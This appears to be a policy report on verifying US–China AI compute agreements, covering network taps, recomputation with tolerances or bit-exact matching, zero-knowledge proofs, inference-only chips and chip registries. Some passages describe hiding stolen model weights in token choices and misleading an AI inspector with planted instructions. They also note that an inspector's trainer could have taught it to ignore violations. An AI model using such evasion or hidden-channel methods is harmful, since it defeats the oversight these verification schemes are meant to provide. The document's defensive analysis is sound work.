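- For taps, engineers have to design suitable devices or identify existing ones. Researchers have to work out how to confirm from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only the declared workload. The two sides also need small, secure clusters in which to do the analysis.
- For sensors, researchers need better models of how workloads use chips and power, and better ways to check the code and data that a prover declares. Engineers also have to develop tamper-proof enclosures for servers.
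- Both approaches need funding, pilot programmes and red-teaming (adversarial testing).

The two views are compatible if the target of weeks or months covers only the installation of a finished design. A large data centre might need only a few hundred devices on its outside cables, which technicians could probably fit quickly. But the design, analysis and adversarial testing have to come first. The prototypes of 2025 and 2026 mostly show that particular parts work, and they provide little evidence of how a complete system would hold up against a hostile state.

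Preparation appears to be going slowly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a verified slowdown of AI development by the United States and China. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for network taps, reports that Amodo assessed the 17 engineering projects that the plan's verification system would need and rated many as not started or not on track.

Some analysts think current prototypes are too imprecise to slow training much. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues for first proving at least one of three measures: accounting for more than 95% of computation, wiping memory every few minutes, or re-running outputs with far smaller errors. Amodo's estimate for memory wipes is 43 minutes, which is far from that standard. Its author later became more hopeful and expected prototypes of some of these measures within months. The article also judges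 that engineers could securely install bandwidth limits with a year of lead time, but is less sure about memory wipes.

Bandwidth limits and taps on outside cables look like the earliest options, perhaps about a year away if someone pays for the engineering and the tests go well. Taps on copper cables will probably take longer, because Cankaya expects a year of work before manufacturing, and that estimate depends on help from the companies that make the switches or signal-boosting chips.

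Governments could also install taps before the analysis methods are ready. The hashes would show whether the stored traffic records had been changed, so a verifier could analyse those records with better software years later. A prover thinking of cheating would then have to worry about future methods as well as current ones. The taps would have to be sound from the first day, because traffic they missed could not be recovered later.

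## What would it take to re-run a rival's workloads without leaking its secrets?

Network taps can show that a prover hasn't altered its records, but a record can be false from the start. A verifier can test a record through recomputation, which means having a third machine run the same job again and comparing the results. That machine needs the model's weights, the code and the users' data, which the prover won't give to a rival.

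### One workload from start to finish

Suppose an American data centre declares that it used a certain model to answer 64 users at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday. The Chinese verifier already has hashes of the traffic, and the data centre's operator has the original data. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the operator also supplies a list of which hashes belong to which job. The verifier doesn't have to trust the list, because a false entry would point to data that don't fit the declared job.

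A month later, after receiving the hashes, the verifier picks this job at random. Because the operator didn't know which job would be picked, it couldn't have prepared an honest record for this one and false ones for the rest. The operator loads the users' questions, the answers and the model into a secure facility with no connection to the outside. The facility checks that the data match the hashes, runs the model on the questions and compares the results with the recorded answers. It then reports only pass or fail and erases its memory.

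Checking text is faster than generating it. A model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, but the facility already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times.

Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the record also has to include the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. The prover shouldn't choose the seed, since it could try different seeds until the model produced the text it wanted.

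A successful re-run shows that the declared code and data produce the declared result. The verifier still needs compute accounting to show that the chips did nothing else. It also needs to know that the job was labeled correctly, and Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an open research problem.

### How many jobs to check

If the verifier checks a fraction p of all jobs, and k of the jobs are false, its chance of checking at least one false job is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.1%, that chance is 63% with 1,000 false jobs and 99.3% with 5,000.

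These figures assume that every check is reliable. If a check detected only one false job in ten, the chance of catching at least one of the 5,000 would fall to 39%.

The result also depends on what counts as a job. A prover could declare a prohibited training run as a single job, which the verifier would have only a 0.1% chance of picking. The verifier should therefore divide the records into pieces that each took the same amount of computing. A run of 300,000 chip-hours would then make 3,000 pieces of 100 chip-hours each, and the verifier would have a 95% chance of picking at least one.

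*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers how many records a verifier needs to check. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding one, whether the prover has a million records or a billion. The verifier's costs therefore needn't grow with the prover's data centres. But if the agreement sets an absolute limit, the total still matters, because 0.1% of a larger total is a larger violation.

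### Why an honest re-run may not match

The same model can give different answers to the same question, even with the same seed, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a chip that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

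An AI chip adds up thousands of numbers in parallel, and its software chooses the fastest order for the number of requests it is handling. The order can slightly change the result, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the system. Usually the difference is too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change too. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave one model the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off and got 80 different answers, according to Karvonen and colleagues.

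*Hawkeye* (2026) warns that small discrepancies can accumulate over a repeated training run until the final weights differ, so even an honest operator might fail an exact comparison.

The verifier could allow for some mismatch between the original output and the re-run, but a prover could use that allowance to hide information. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) studies attacks that smuggle out a model's weights by changing how the system generates text. If a prover could choose between two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions, it could hide one bit in every 50 tokens. A data centre with 200,000 chips might generate 300 million tokens per second, enough to hide six million bits per second. The taps would record all of that text but would not reveal the hidden message.

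### Checking with a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues developed a test that tolerates rounding differences. The verifier uses the prover's seed, which leaves the model very few valid ways to continue, and more than 98% of tokens match. When a token differs, the verifier scores how far it is from the expected one, giving a low score to a near tie and a high score to a token the model would hardly ever have picked. The verifier then averages the scores over many tokens.

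The researchers tested this on three small models, with the false alarm rate set at 1%. From 300 tokens, they could tell almost perfectly whether an operator had swapped in a version with weights compressed to four bits. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The test was weaker when the honest runs came from different types of chip. For one model, the test's standard score then failed to detect a slight increase in randomness.

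A second version of the test, which compares compressed samples of the model's internal numbers, needed only two tokens to detect the compressed model. However, it can't show that the model wrote the text, because a prover could write any text, run the declared model over it and submit the matching internal numbers.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is also high for a treaty. A verifier that made 1,000 independent checks a day would get about ten false alarms from an honest prover. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated each one as a violation, but if it dismissed them all, a prover could pass off real cheating as noise.

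### Matching every bit

Cankaya argues that verifiers don't have to accept this noise. On NVIDIA chips, the tests of ordinary inference software gave identical results every time if five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- the way the operator split the model across chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests the chips processed together, called the batch size

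The first four rarely change while a model is in use, so the operator mainly has to record one extra number at each step. The exception was software in which parts of a chip add their results to a running total in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. Cankaya found this only in some models with weights compressed to whole numbers.

Cankaya also built a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how four types of NVIDIA chip round numbers. In one test it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. A Chinese verifier could therefore check work done on American AI chips without using one. The prover wouldn't have to store all the intermediate numbers, because a hash of one set from the end of the calculation would reveal a change almost anywhere before it.

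The checks need only modest computing power. Cankaya's example is to check 3,200 conversations a day, each of 6,000 tokens, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The arithmetic alone would keep about three large server processors busy, and imitating the rounding would take at least ten times as many. Checking ten times as many conversations, each of 100,000 tokens, would take a few hundred processors for the arithmetic, and again at least ten times as many with the rounding.

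Exact matching prevents operators from hiding anything in rounding differences, and it can also expose secret work. If an operator slips undeclared requests into a batch, the larger batch often changes the rounding of the declared answers. Efforts to make AI more reproducible can remove this clue. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, uses software whose results don't depend on batch size, which makes re-running easier but means that added requests no longer change the rounding. An agreement might have to require software whose results do depend on batch size.

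The system in *LLM-42* (2026) generates text as usual, then checks it and rolls back if the result isn't reproducible. It is meant for selected tasks, such as audits, but if a verifier chooses which jobs to check after they have run, the operator would need to use it for every job.

Cankaya's program has so far imitated a model with four billion weights. It doesn't yet cover the designs that most leading models use, which activate only part of the network for each token. It also doesn't cover training, where results more often depend on which part of the chip finishes first. DeepSeek already prefers training software that avoids this, so it may be possible to re-run training exactly, but the prover would have to adopt such software before the run began.

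### A data centre both sides trust

The simplest secure facility to describe is a small data centre that the two countries build and guard together. The two main parts of the scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* are a mutually verified data centre and monitoring hardware in the prover's own buildings.

The computing cluster that both sides trust to re-run the work could be quite small. If a country had a million AI chips and the verifier re-ran 0.1% of their work, about 1,000 chips could keep up, and fewer if much of the work was text. However, Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Both sides would depend on the same machines, so a backdoor could leak the prover's weights or make a failed check look like a pass.

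Moving the building to a neutral country would prevent either side from controlling the site, but it would also mean sending highly valuable files abroad, where the rival's spies could operate more freely than in the prover's country and the host government might also try to obtain the files. *A system overview* instead requires that confidential data never leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form. That seems more acceptable to the prover, but the verifier then has to trust a facility on its rival's territory.

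### Two machines that must agree

The facility could instead use the cross-check proposed for monitoring devices, in which each side supplies a machine and a result is released only if both machines agree. This protects the verifier, because its machine would not confirm a false pass. The verifier's machine has to hold the prover's secrets while it works, but the prover is protected as long as that machine can't send them anywhere. The prover could keep it in a sealed room, wipe it after each job and never let it leave the building.

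The released results also reveal very little. A thousand pass-or-fail answers a day contain at most 1,000 bits. A model with 400 billion weights of four bits each has 1.6 trillion bits, so copying it this way would take more than four million years. A rival that chose what the test measured could still learn a small secret, such as whether a model uses a particular technique, so both sides have to approve the test in advance.

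The verifier's machine could also send a signal by deliberately disagreeing, since both sides would notice the missing result. This would be a slow and risky way to spy, because each disagreement would start an investigation. But machines also disagree by accident, for instance when a stray particle flips a bit. *A system overview* says the parties need to agree on a series of steps for investigating a mismatch, each disclosing more than the last, until they can tell whether a fault or cheating caused it.

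This arrangement works best with exact re-running. If American and Chinese chips round differently, their results will differ even when both sides are honest, unless both machines imitate the chip that did the original work. *A system overview* also advises each side to distrust any processor that it didn't make and assemble at home. By that standard, the United States couldn't rely on AI chips made in Taiwan. Software that runs on ordinary processors helps because a country can use slower chips from its own factories.

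### Proofs instead of a shared facility

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. The prover produces the proof on its own machines and the verifier checks it on separate ones, so neither has to trust the other's hardware.

To make such a proof, the prover first publishes a commitment to the weights, which locks in their values without revealing them. It then rewrites the model's calculation as a very large set of equations between whole numbers. Many of these equations are long sums, and a method called sumcheck can confirm a sum of about a billion terms in 30 short rounds. In each round, the prover answers a random challenge with a simple formula that has to fit its previous answers. A prover that lied about the total would almost certainly contradict itself. The prover mixes random numbers into its answers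 to keep the weights hidden.

The overhead comes from doing this for every step of the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that AI chips are built for fast, low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on larger numbers. The prover also has to commit to intermediate results that can take up far more memory than the model.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that makes zero-knowledge proofs for a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), proving took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it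 in about 20 seconds. Preparing the model took 39 minutes, and that preparation was enough for about 16 million requests.

Proving time has fallen quickly. FlashProve needs about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens, while Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours for the same number of tokens from the same model.

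A faster proof may hide less or prove something narrower. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves whole replies, including the random choices, but doesn't hide the weights. About 19,000 of its proofs would contain enough information to reconstruct the weights, so the system suits models that are already public. A FlashProve proof is narrower because, by default, it confirms only the next token after a given text.

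| System | What it proves | Largest model tested | Hides the weights? | Time compared with the ordinary job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | The next token, after up to 1,024 tokens | 400 billion weights | Yes | 72–94 times |
| Sable | A whole reply, up to 16,384 tokens | 32 billion weights | No | 41–50 times |
| VeriLoRA | One step of a limited kind of training | 13 billion weights | Yes | About 1,000 times |

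The last row comes from Xia and colleagues' survey and covers a method that trains a small add-on to a model without changing the original weights.

Random sampling greatly reduces this overhead, because the prover has to generate proofs only for the jobs that the verifier picks. If a proof takes 94 times as much compute as the job itself, proving 0.1% of inference would add about 9% to a data centre's work. If it takes 1,000 times as much, proving 0.1% of training steps would double the work.

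Changing how the data centre runs its models may be the larger burden. Proofs work on whole numbers, so the operator has to use a whole-number version of the model for all its work. Otherwise, the proof will cover a different calculation from the one that produced the answer. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of one model picked the same most likely token as the original only 86% of the time. With 32 requests at once, it also generated text at 79% of the speed of a common compressed version. That slowdown would affect every job, including those that nobody checked.

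Some proofs take less computation but give weaker assurance. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the prover commits to a record of the whole calculation and then opens randomly chosen parts of it. This cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but the verifier sees only the parts it samples. For training, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took about 131 seconds to prove most of one test on a model with 13 billion weights. Such a test can show that a finished model reaches a claimed score, but not how the prover trained it or how much computing the training used.

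*A system overview* treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup to adopt if they mature. That still seems right for training, but for inference they are becoming a serious alternative to a secure facility. FlashProve has its own security gaps, though. Infobae notes that the time taken to make a proof could leak information about the weights, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the working code matches the design it proved secure.

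### AI inspectors

Re-running a job doesn't show what the job was for. If an agreement banned AI-assisted fraud, someone would have to read users' conversations to find it, and if it banned a certain kind of research, someone would have to understand the code. A human inspector could do both, but would remember the prover's secrets.

An AI model could inspect the workload inside the secure facility and answer a few agreed questions. The operator would then wipe the machine, erasing everything the model had seen. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system both sides trust might check complex properties this way without revealing anything else, but they add that this would require favourable developments in AI.

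The AI inspector would need to be hard to fool. The prover could write its code to look harmless or plant instructions in the data to mislead the model, and the side that trained the inspector might have taught it to ignore certain violations. Each side could bring its own inspector, but a disagreement between them would be weaker evidence of cheating than a mismatch between two calculations of the same sum, because two models can disagree about whether research is dangerous even when nobody has cheated. The inspector should choose its answers from a fixed list, since it could hide secrets in the wording of anything it wrote freely.

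AI inspectors seem most useful for picking out the few records that deserve closer examination from a large number. Using them for the final verdict would require trusting them much more.

### What makes recomputation slow to prepare

An operator has to start keeping records before it runs the work that a verifier will want to check. If it doesn't log its software versions and batch sizes in March, nobody can re-run its March workloads exactly in June. Logging takes little effort, but the two sides have to agree on what to log, and the operator may have to replace software that gives different results each time. A training run can last for months, so operators would be reluctant to change its software halfway through.

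Researchers then have to find out how often honest jobs fail the check by testing many combinations of chips, software and models. They will have to repeat some of those tests for each new generation of chips. Negotiators need the results before they can set a sensible tolerance or agree on what happens after a failed check.

The facility will probably take the longest to prepare. Each side has to choose or build machines it trusts, let the other side examine how they connect, and try to break the whole arrangement. Two machines in a sealed room at the prover's site could be ready sooner than a jointly built data centre, because they need no new building and no agreement on a common supplier. Engineers could practise the full procedure on openly available models before either government risks a valuable one.

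Verification of training will probably lag behind verification of inference. Cankaya's exact matching and FlashProve cover only inference, while an agreement to declare large training runs would depend on checking training. Until methods for checking training improve, a verifier could re-run short stretches between saved copies of a model and accept small differences in the results, but it would first have to learn how much a dishonest prover could hide in those differences.

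## Could chips be made that run AI models but cannot train them?

Because training is harder to check than inference, governments might prefer chips that can't train models. A verifier would then have far fewer chips to watch closely. But training and inference use much the same arithmetic, so a designer has to remove something that only training needs.

### What training needs that inference doesn't

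To answer a user, a chip performs a forward pass. It multiplies the input by the model's weights, layer by layer, to predict the next token, and the weights don't change.

Training also begins with a forward pass, but then adds three steps:

1. The chip compares the prediction with the right answer and works back through the layers, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The results are called gradients. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.
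2. Chips that are working on different data exchange their gradients and combine them.
3. The chips use the combined gradients to adjust the weights, then start again with new data.

Training takes more memory too, because the chips have to store gradients and other running totals for every weight. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per weight, compared with two or fewer for inference. A model with 70 billion weights would need about 1,120 gigabytes to train and 140 to run, not counting intermediate results.

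A designer could target any of these needs, but a determined state would have a possible response to each:

| What training needs | What a designer could do | How a state might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Backward passes | Build in only the sequence of operations that inference uses | Use methods that learn from forward passes alone |
| Weights that change constantly | Put the weights in memory that nobody can rewrite | Train small add-ons instead |
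| Extra memory | Provide little more than the model needs | Spread the training over more chips |
| Fast exchange of gradients | Provide only slow connections between groups of chips | Use methods that communicate less |

Backward passes are especially hard to rule out. Like forward passes, they consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so a programmable chip that can do one can usually do the other. Fixing the sequence of operations in the circuits would prevent this but also restrict the chip to models with one general design.

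### Chips that are only better at inference

Several companies already sell chips for inference. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qualcomm's AI200 and AI250 as examples. MIRI distinguishes chips that specialise in inference from chips deliberately designed to be unable to train models. It thinks two specialised products, Sohu and Groq's chips, would probably be inefficient at the main stage of training, if they work for it at all. But a determined state might be able to use them anyway.

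A state can make up for inefficient chips by using more of them. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. If inference chips could train at 5% of the speed of those chips, two million could do the same job, and at 0.01%, it would take a billion.

Whether a chip is bad enough at training therefore depends on how many a country has. Designers would need to know roughly how many chips an agreement would allow, and they would have to assume that the country's engineers would develop much better training software than existed when the chip was tested.

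### Building the model into the chip

The Canadian company Taalas sells the most extreme kind of inference chip. Its HC1 permanently contains Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. AI Central's *Hardwired* explains that the weights are in read-only memory, where a single transistor can store four bits and do the associated multiplication. Ordinary AI chips use roughly 90% of their energy moving data. The HC1 avoids much of that movement, so it can generate about 17,000 tokens per second for one user on about 200 watts. That is eight to nine times as fast as the previous record holder, a Cerebras chip that can also train models.

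Nobody can load a different model onto an HC1, but the chip has a small rewritable memory that holds the current conversation and any adapters, which are small add-ons that customise a model. An owner might be able to train an adapter on the chip by making random changes and keeping those that improve the answers, which takes only forward passes. This could teach the model something that the agreement prohibits, though it wouldn't turn a small model into a frontier one. A version of the chip for use under a treaty might have to accept only approved adapters.

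The HC1 also holds far fewer weights than a leading model has. Its eight billion weights fill an 815-square-millimetre chip, which is close to the largest that standard equipment can print. At that density, DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights would fill 84 chips, which engineers would have to connect.

Another problem is keeping the weights secret. A developer would have to give its weights to the chip factory, and a rival that got hold of the chips could try to read the weights with a microscope. This didn't matter for Llama, because Meta had already published its weights, but OpenAI or Anthropic would care a lot and might insist on keeping every chip in a guarded building.

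A chip with rewritable memory could instead check for a digital signature and load only approved models. This would protect the weights better and let the owner change models. But a state that defeated the signature check could load any model. No software attack can rewrite weights that are part of the circuit.

### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 the Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility, led by Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, published a plan based on inference-only chips. The group considers a situation in which world leaders would prefer to pause AI development if they could be confident that others were pausing too. It concludes that a pause of at least a decade would then be feasible. The executive summary, quoted by Weinberg (2026), in *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?*, sets out three main changes:

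- Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models.
- They would make inference-only chips instead. These would run approved models quickly but would be of no practical use for training new frontier models, "even if stolen or seized".
- Governments would phase out most or all of the training-capable chips made before the pause.

In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write that the phase-out of training-capable chips would begin once factories were making inference-only chips in quantity. Some training-capable chips could remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves", for research that is declared and open to view. The plan relies on governments controlling the chip supply chain, which a few companies dominate.

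The main advantage of inference-only chips over monitoring ordinary chips is that countries could keep adding computing power without making a secret training run easier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if compute grows during a pause, a country that breaks the agreement can move ahead sooner. Suppose a prohibited run would occupy all of a country's chips for a year. If the country's computing power doubled every year, then after five years the same run would take only 11 days. If all the new chips were inference-only, the run would still take a year, and longer as the old chips went out of use.

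Verification could also be less intrusive. Inspectors could check the design and a sample of finished chips at the factory, and would then have less need to monitor how each chip was used over the following years. They would still have to scan some chips for hidden training circuits.

### How long could the pause last?

Eichengreen and colleagues say that a pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. That condition is very important. Suppose that when the pause starts, a run large enough to advance the frontier would need a million training-capable chips for several months. The number needed later would depend on how much the required computation fell each year:

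| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4,100 | 17 |
| 2-fold | 31,000 | 980 |
| 1.5-fold | 132,000 | 17,000 |
| 1.2-fold | 402,000 | 161,000 |

The first row uses the rate that Scher and Thiergart cite for recent years. If that rate continued for a decade, no verifier could realistically find the 17 chips. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers test new training methods by training models and would have much less hardware to do so. But AI systems running on permitted chips could do some of the theoretical work, and nobody knows how far the rate would fall. A ten-year pause looks plausible if efficiency improves by 1.5-fold a year or less. If it improves twofold a year, a verifier would have to find a hidden cluster of about 1,000 chips, which is too small for most existing methods.

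### When could the chips be ready?

An inference-only chip would need at least two years of design and testing, followed by mass production. AI may shorten the design work. *"This is how AI should be used"* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the usual development time in half for its Jalapeño chip, which it designed with help from AI. But OpenAI only had to show that its chip worked, while the designers of an inference-only chip would also have to show that a hostile state couldn't train on it. Attackers can only test that properly on finished chips.

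Designers may be able to do most of this work before anyone has chosen a model. Taalas can change the model by altering only two of the chip's metal layers, according to Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*. It can't do this once a chip has left the factory. Engineers could therefore develop the basic chip and test it against attacks in advance, then add a model once the governments had agreed on one, though the model would have to fit the design.

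If the research starts only when the pause does, governments could halt production of training-capable chips immediately, but there would then be no new AI chips for two years or more. Companies would strongly resist this, because at the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world's AI computing power would otherwise have grown about 11-fold in two years. Alternatively, governments could let factories keep making ordinary chips until the replacements were ready. About 91% of the world's training-capable computing power would then have been made after the signing, and governments would have to phase out all of it as well as the older chips.

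In either case, the pause would initially depend on monitoring existing chips. Fithian told Nautilus that governments would have to find and register the vast majority of them and verify that they weren't being used for training, with tools that are still in development. Network taps and bandwidth limits would therefore have to be ready before inference-only chips, even if those chips later replaced most of the existing hardware.

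### Could AI keep improving anyway?

Much of modern training consists of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes only forward passes. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that how growing inference compute affects governance depends on whether developers use it to serve customers or as part of training.

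Suppose 80% of the computing in a reinforcement learning run goes into generating attempts. If inference-only chips could do that part, a state that would have needed 100,000 training-capable chips would need only 20,000. The weights change after each adjustment, so the chips generating attempts must keep loading new versions of the model. A chip that is bad at training but runs any model could do this easily, but a chip with fixed weights or one that loads only approved models could not.

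Holliday told Nautilus that inference-only chips could be set up to run only approved models. Without this restriction, the new chips would be a large supply of hardware for reinforcement learning, the most inference-heavy part of training. Even with the restriction, a state could use an approved model to write examples for training another model, though it would still need enough hidden chips to do the training.

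Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer or running many copies together. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls this a substitution of inference for training, and finds that hardware controls can become harder to evade as the substitution gets more efficient, because inference needs hardware too. But inference-only chips would make these improvements cheaper. An agreement meant to keep AI capabilities from increasing would therefore have to limit the amount of inference or be careful about which models it approved. The hardwired pause aims only to stop people and AI systems from training more powerful models.

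New training methods are harder to plan for. The working group's summary makes an exception for "an unforeseen methodological breakthrough", and a pause would give states a reason to look for one. Methods that train models using only forward passes already exist, though they tend to be much less efficient for large models. Fixed weights would give the best protection, because any method of training a whole model has to change its weights.

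### Would anyone buy a chip tied to one model?

AMD, one of NVIDIA's main competitors, announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). But analysts quoted by Network World expect model-specific chips to suit only a small part of the market, such as customer service and fraud detection, where the same model can do the job for a long time. In other uses, a better model may make the chip obsolete within months.

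Eichengreen and colleagues reply that a pause would solve this problem, because new frontier models would stop appearing. A $10,000 chip costs $20,000 a year if its model is obsolete after six months, but $2,000 a year if the model stays in use for five years.

This reply works for the pause itself, but the chips have to be developed before then, while models are still changing quickly. Companies may pay for small chips that suit stable commercial tasks, but they have little reason to pay for chips that hold a frontier model and can withstand a state's attempts to train on them. Governments would probably have to fund that work.

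Fixed weights also make mistakes harder to correct. If someone discovered two years into a pause that an approved model would help people make biological weapons, its developer couldn't send out a new version. Operators could add filters or an approved adapter, but if those didn't work, they would have to switch off the chips and wait for replacements.

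## Which preparations become harder the longer they wait?

Governments have to find training-capable chips before they can phase them out, and every month of sales and resales adds to that work. Factory output becomes harder to reconstruct if nobody records it at the time. Model weights also need early protection, because once someone steals or publishes a model, nobody can get every copy back.

### Tracking chips after they leave the factory

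A chain of custody is a record of everyone who has held an object. For an AI chip, it would begin with a serial number at the factory and gain an entry each time someone sold, moved or scrapped the chip. A chip registry collects these entries for all chips. Inspectors could subtract the number of scrapped chips from the number ever made, then check whether the rest were at their recorded locations.

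Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a case in Singapore in which the cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may not have gone to China, since some could have been in storage or awaiting installation. But comparing the two figures showed investigators how many chips to look for.

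The chain of custody can break at any sale, and NVIDIA's chips often pass through server makers and distributors before they reach a data centre. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware to a company that sent much of it on to China. Labels don't help much, because they can be swapped. In another case, 80,000 Hours reports, smugglers replaced the NVIDIA labels with those of a made-up brand. A registry should therefore identify newer chips by their private keys where it can. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) also calls for stronger checks on resellers and distributors.

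Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip from 2023.) The estimate combines two methods. First, Epoch added up the publicly alleged cases, which came to almost 300,000, and assumed that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of the smuggling. This gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000.

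In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart recommended that governments closely track H100 resales throughout 2025. But Epoch AI estimates that smuggling rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

### What a 2% gap leaves

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. A registry that accounted for 98% of them would miss 400,000 H100-equivalents. Newer chips are more than twice as powerful as an H100, so the missing compute could be fewer than 200,000 physical chips.

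The gap in computing power would be more than a quarter of the size of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI lists as the largest AI data centre, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents. It would be four times the size of Colossus 1 in September 2024, when Colossus 1 was the largest.

We use Grok 4, a 2025 model that required about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, to gauge what someone could train with the missing chips. As in the earlier accounting example, we assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The table takes each country's share of the world's compute from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which gives 72% for the United States and about 10% for China.

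| Whose chips | Total (H100-equivalents) | A 2% gap | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, end of 2025 | 20 million | 400,000 | 36 days |
| United States, end of 2025 | 14.4 million | 288,000 | 50 days |
| China, end of 2025 | 2 million | 40,000 | About a year |
| World, end of 2026 (projected) | 53 million | 1.1 million | 14 days |

The last row assumes that sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with the recent trend reported by Epoch AI. The missing chips would also have to belong to one country and be used together, which is unlikely if they are scattered among hundreds of small owners. Still, the same percentage of missing chips can be tolerable for one country and dangerous for another. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to demand a more complete count of American chips than American negotiators demanded of Chinese ones, or to ask for a limit on the number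 of missing chips rather than the percentage.

The gap is already larger than 2%, because the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China amount to about 3% of the world total. Only about 16 million of the 20 million chips were operating, and many of the others were probably in transit or awaiting installation. Those roughly 4 million chips are ten times the 2% gap, so a registry has to track chips in warehouses as well as data centres.

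Most chips should be fairly easy to register. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and they presumably know which chips they have. If those five accounted for all of their chips, a registry missing 2% of the world total would be missing about 7% of everyone else's chips.

### Why the records should start now

Outsiders can't reconstruct the records accurately. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies on company reports, analysts' estimates and news stories, and the plausible range for most of its figures spans about a factor of two. Looking for data centres doesn't provide the missing information either, because Epoch AI's list of known sites covers only 26% of the compute that companies have sold (Cottier 2026, *Largest AI Data Center*).

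Estimates from usage are even rougher. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates that China's AI services and training need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumes that 20% of the country's chips are working at any moment, which gives a total stock of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million.

Chip companies and their customers have much better information in their own files, but they may not keep it forever. A distributor can close, a cloud company can sell its old servers in bulk, and the employees who remember a sale can leave. If sales keep growing at the recent rate, starting a registry at the end of 2027 instead of the end of 2026 will leave about 83 million more H100-equivalents to trace.

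The one advantage of delay is that old chips wear out, so a chip that disappeared in 2024 may no longer work in 2030. But governments can't count on old chips failing before they become useful for a violation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a missing chip that lasts three more years will be able to do 27 times as much.

Several organisations have proposed ways to start tracking AI chip sales. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) includes a draft AI chip notification requirement for the US export rules. IFP recommends that chip companies track their customers and that the Commerce Department use the information to build a registry. Companies that want to keep their sales confidential could give a government only a hash of each month's records, and reveal the records if an agreement required it.

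The registry should also list who operates each chip and who rents chips in large numbers, because a list of owners alone wouldn't show who uses the chips. US rules allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad that they aren't allowed to buy. IFP notes that, according to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on NVIDIA chips in Thailand.

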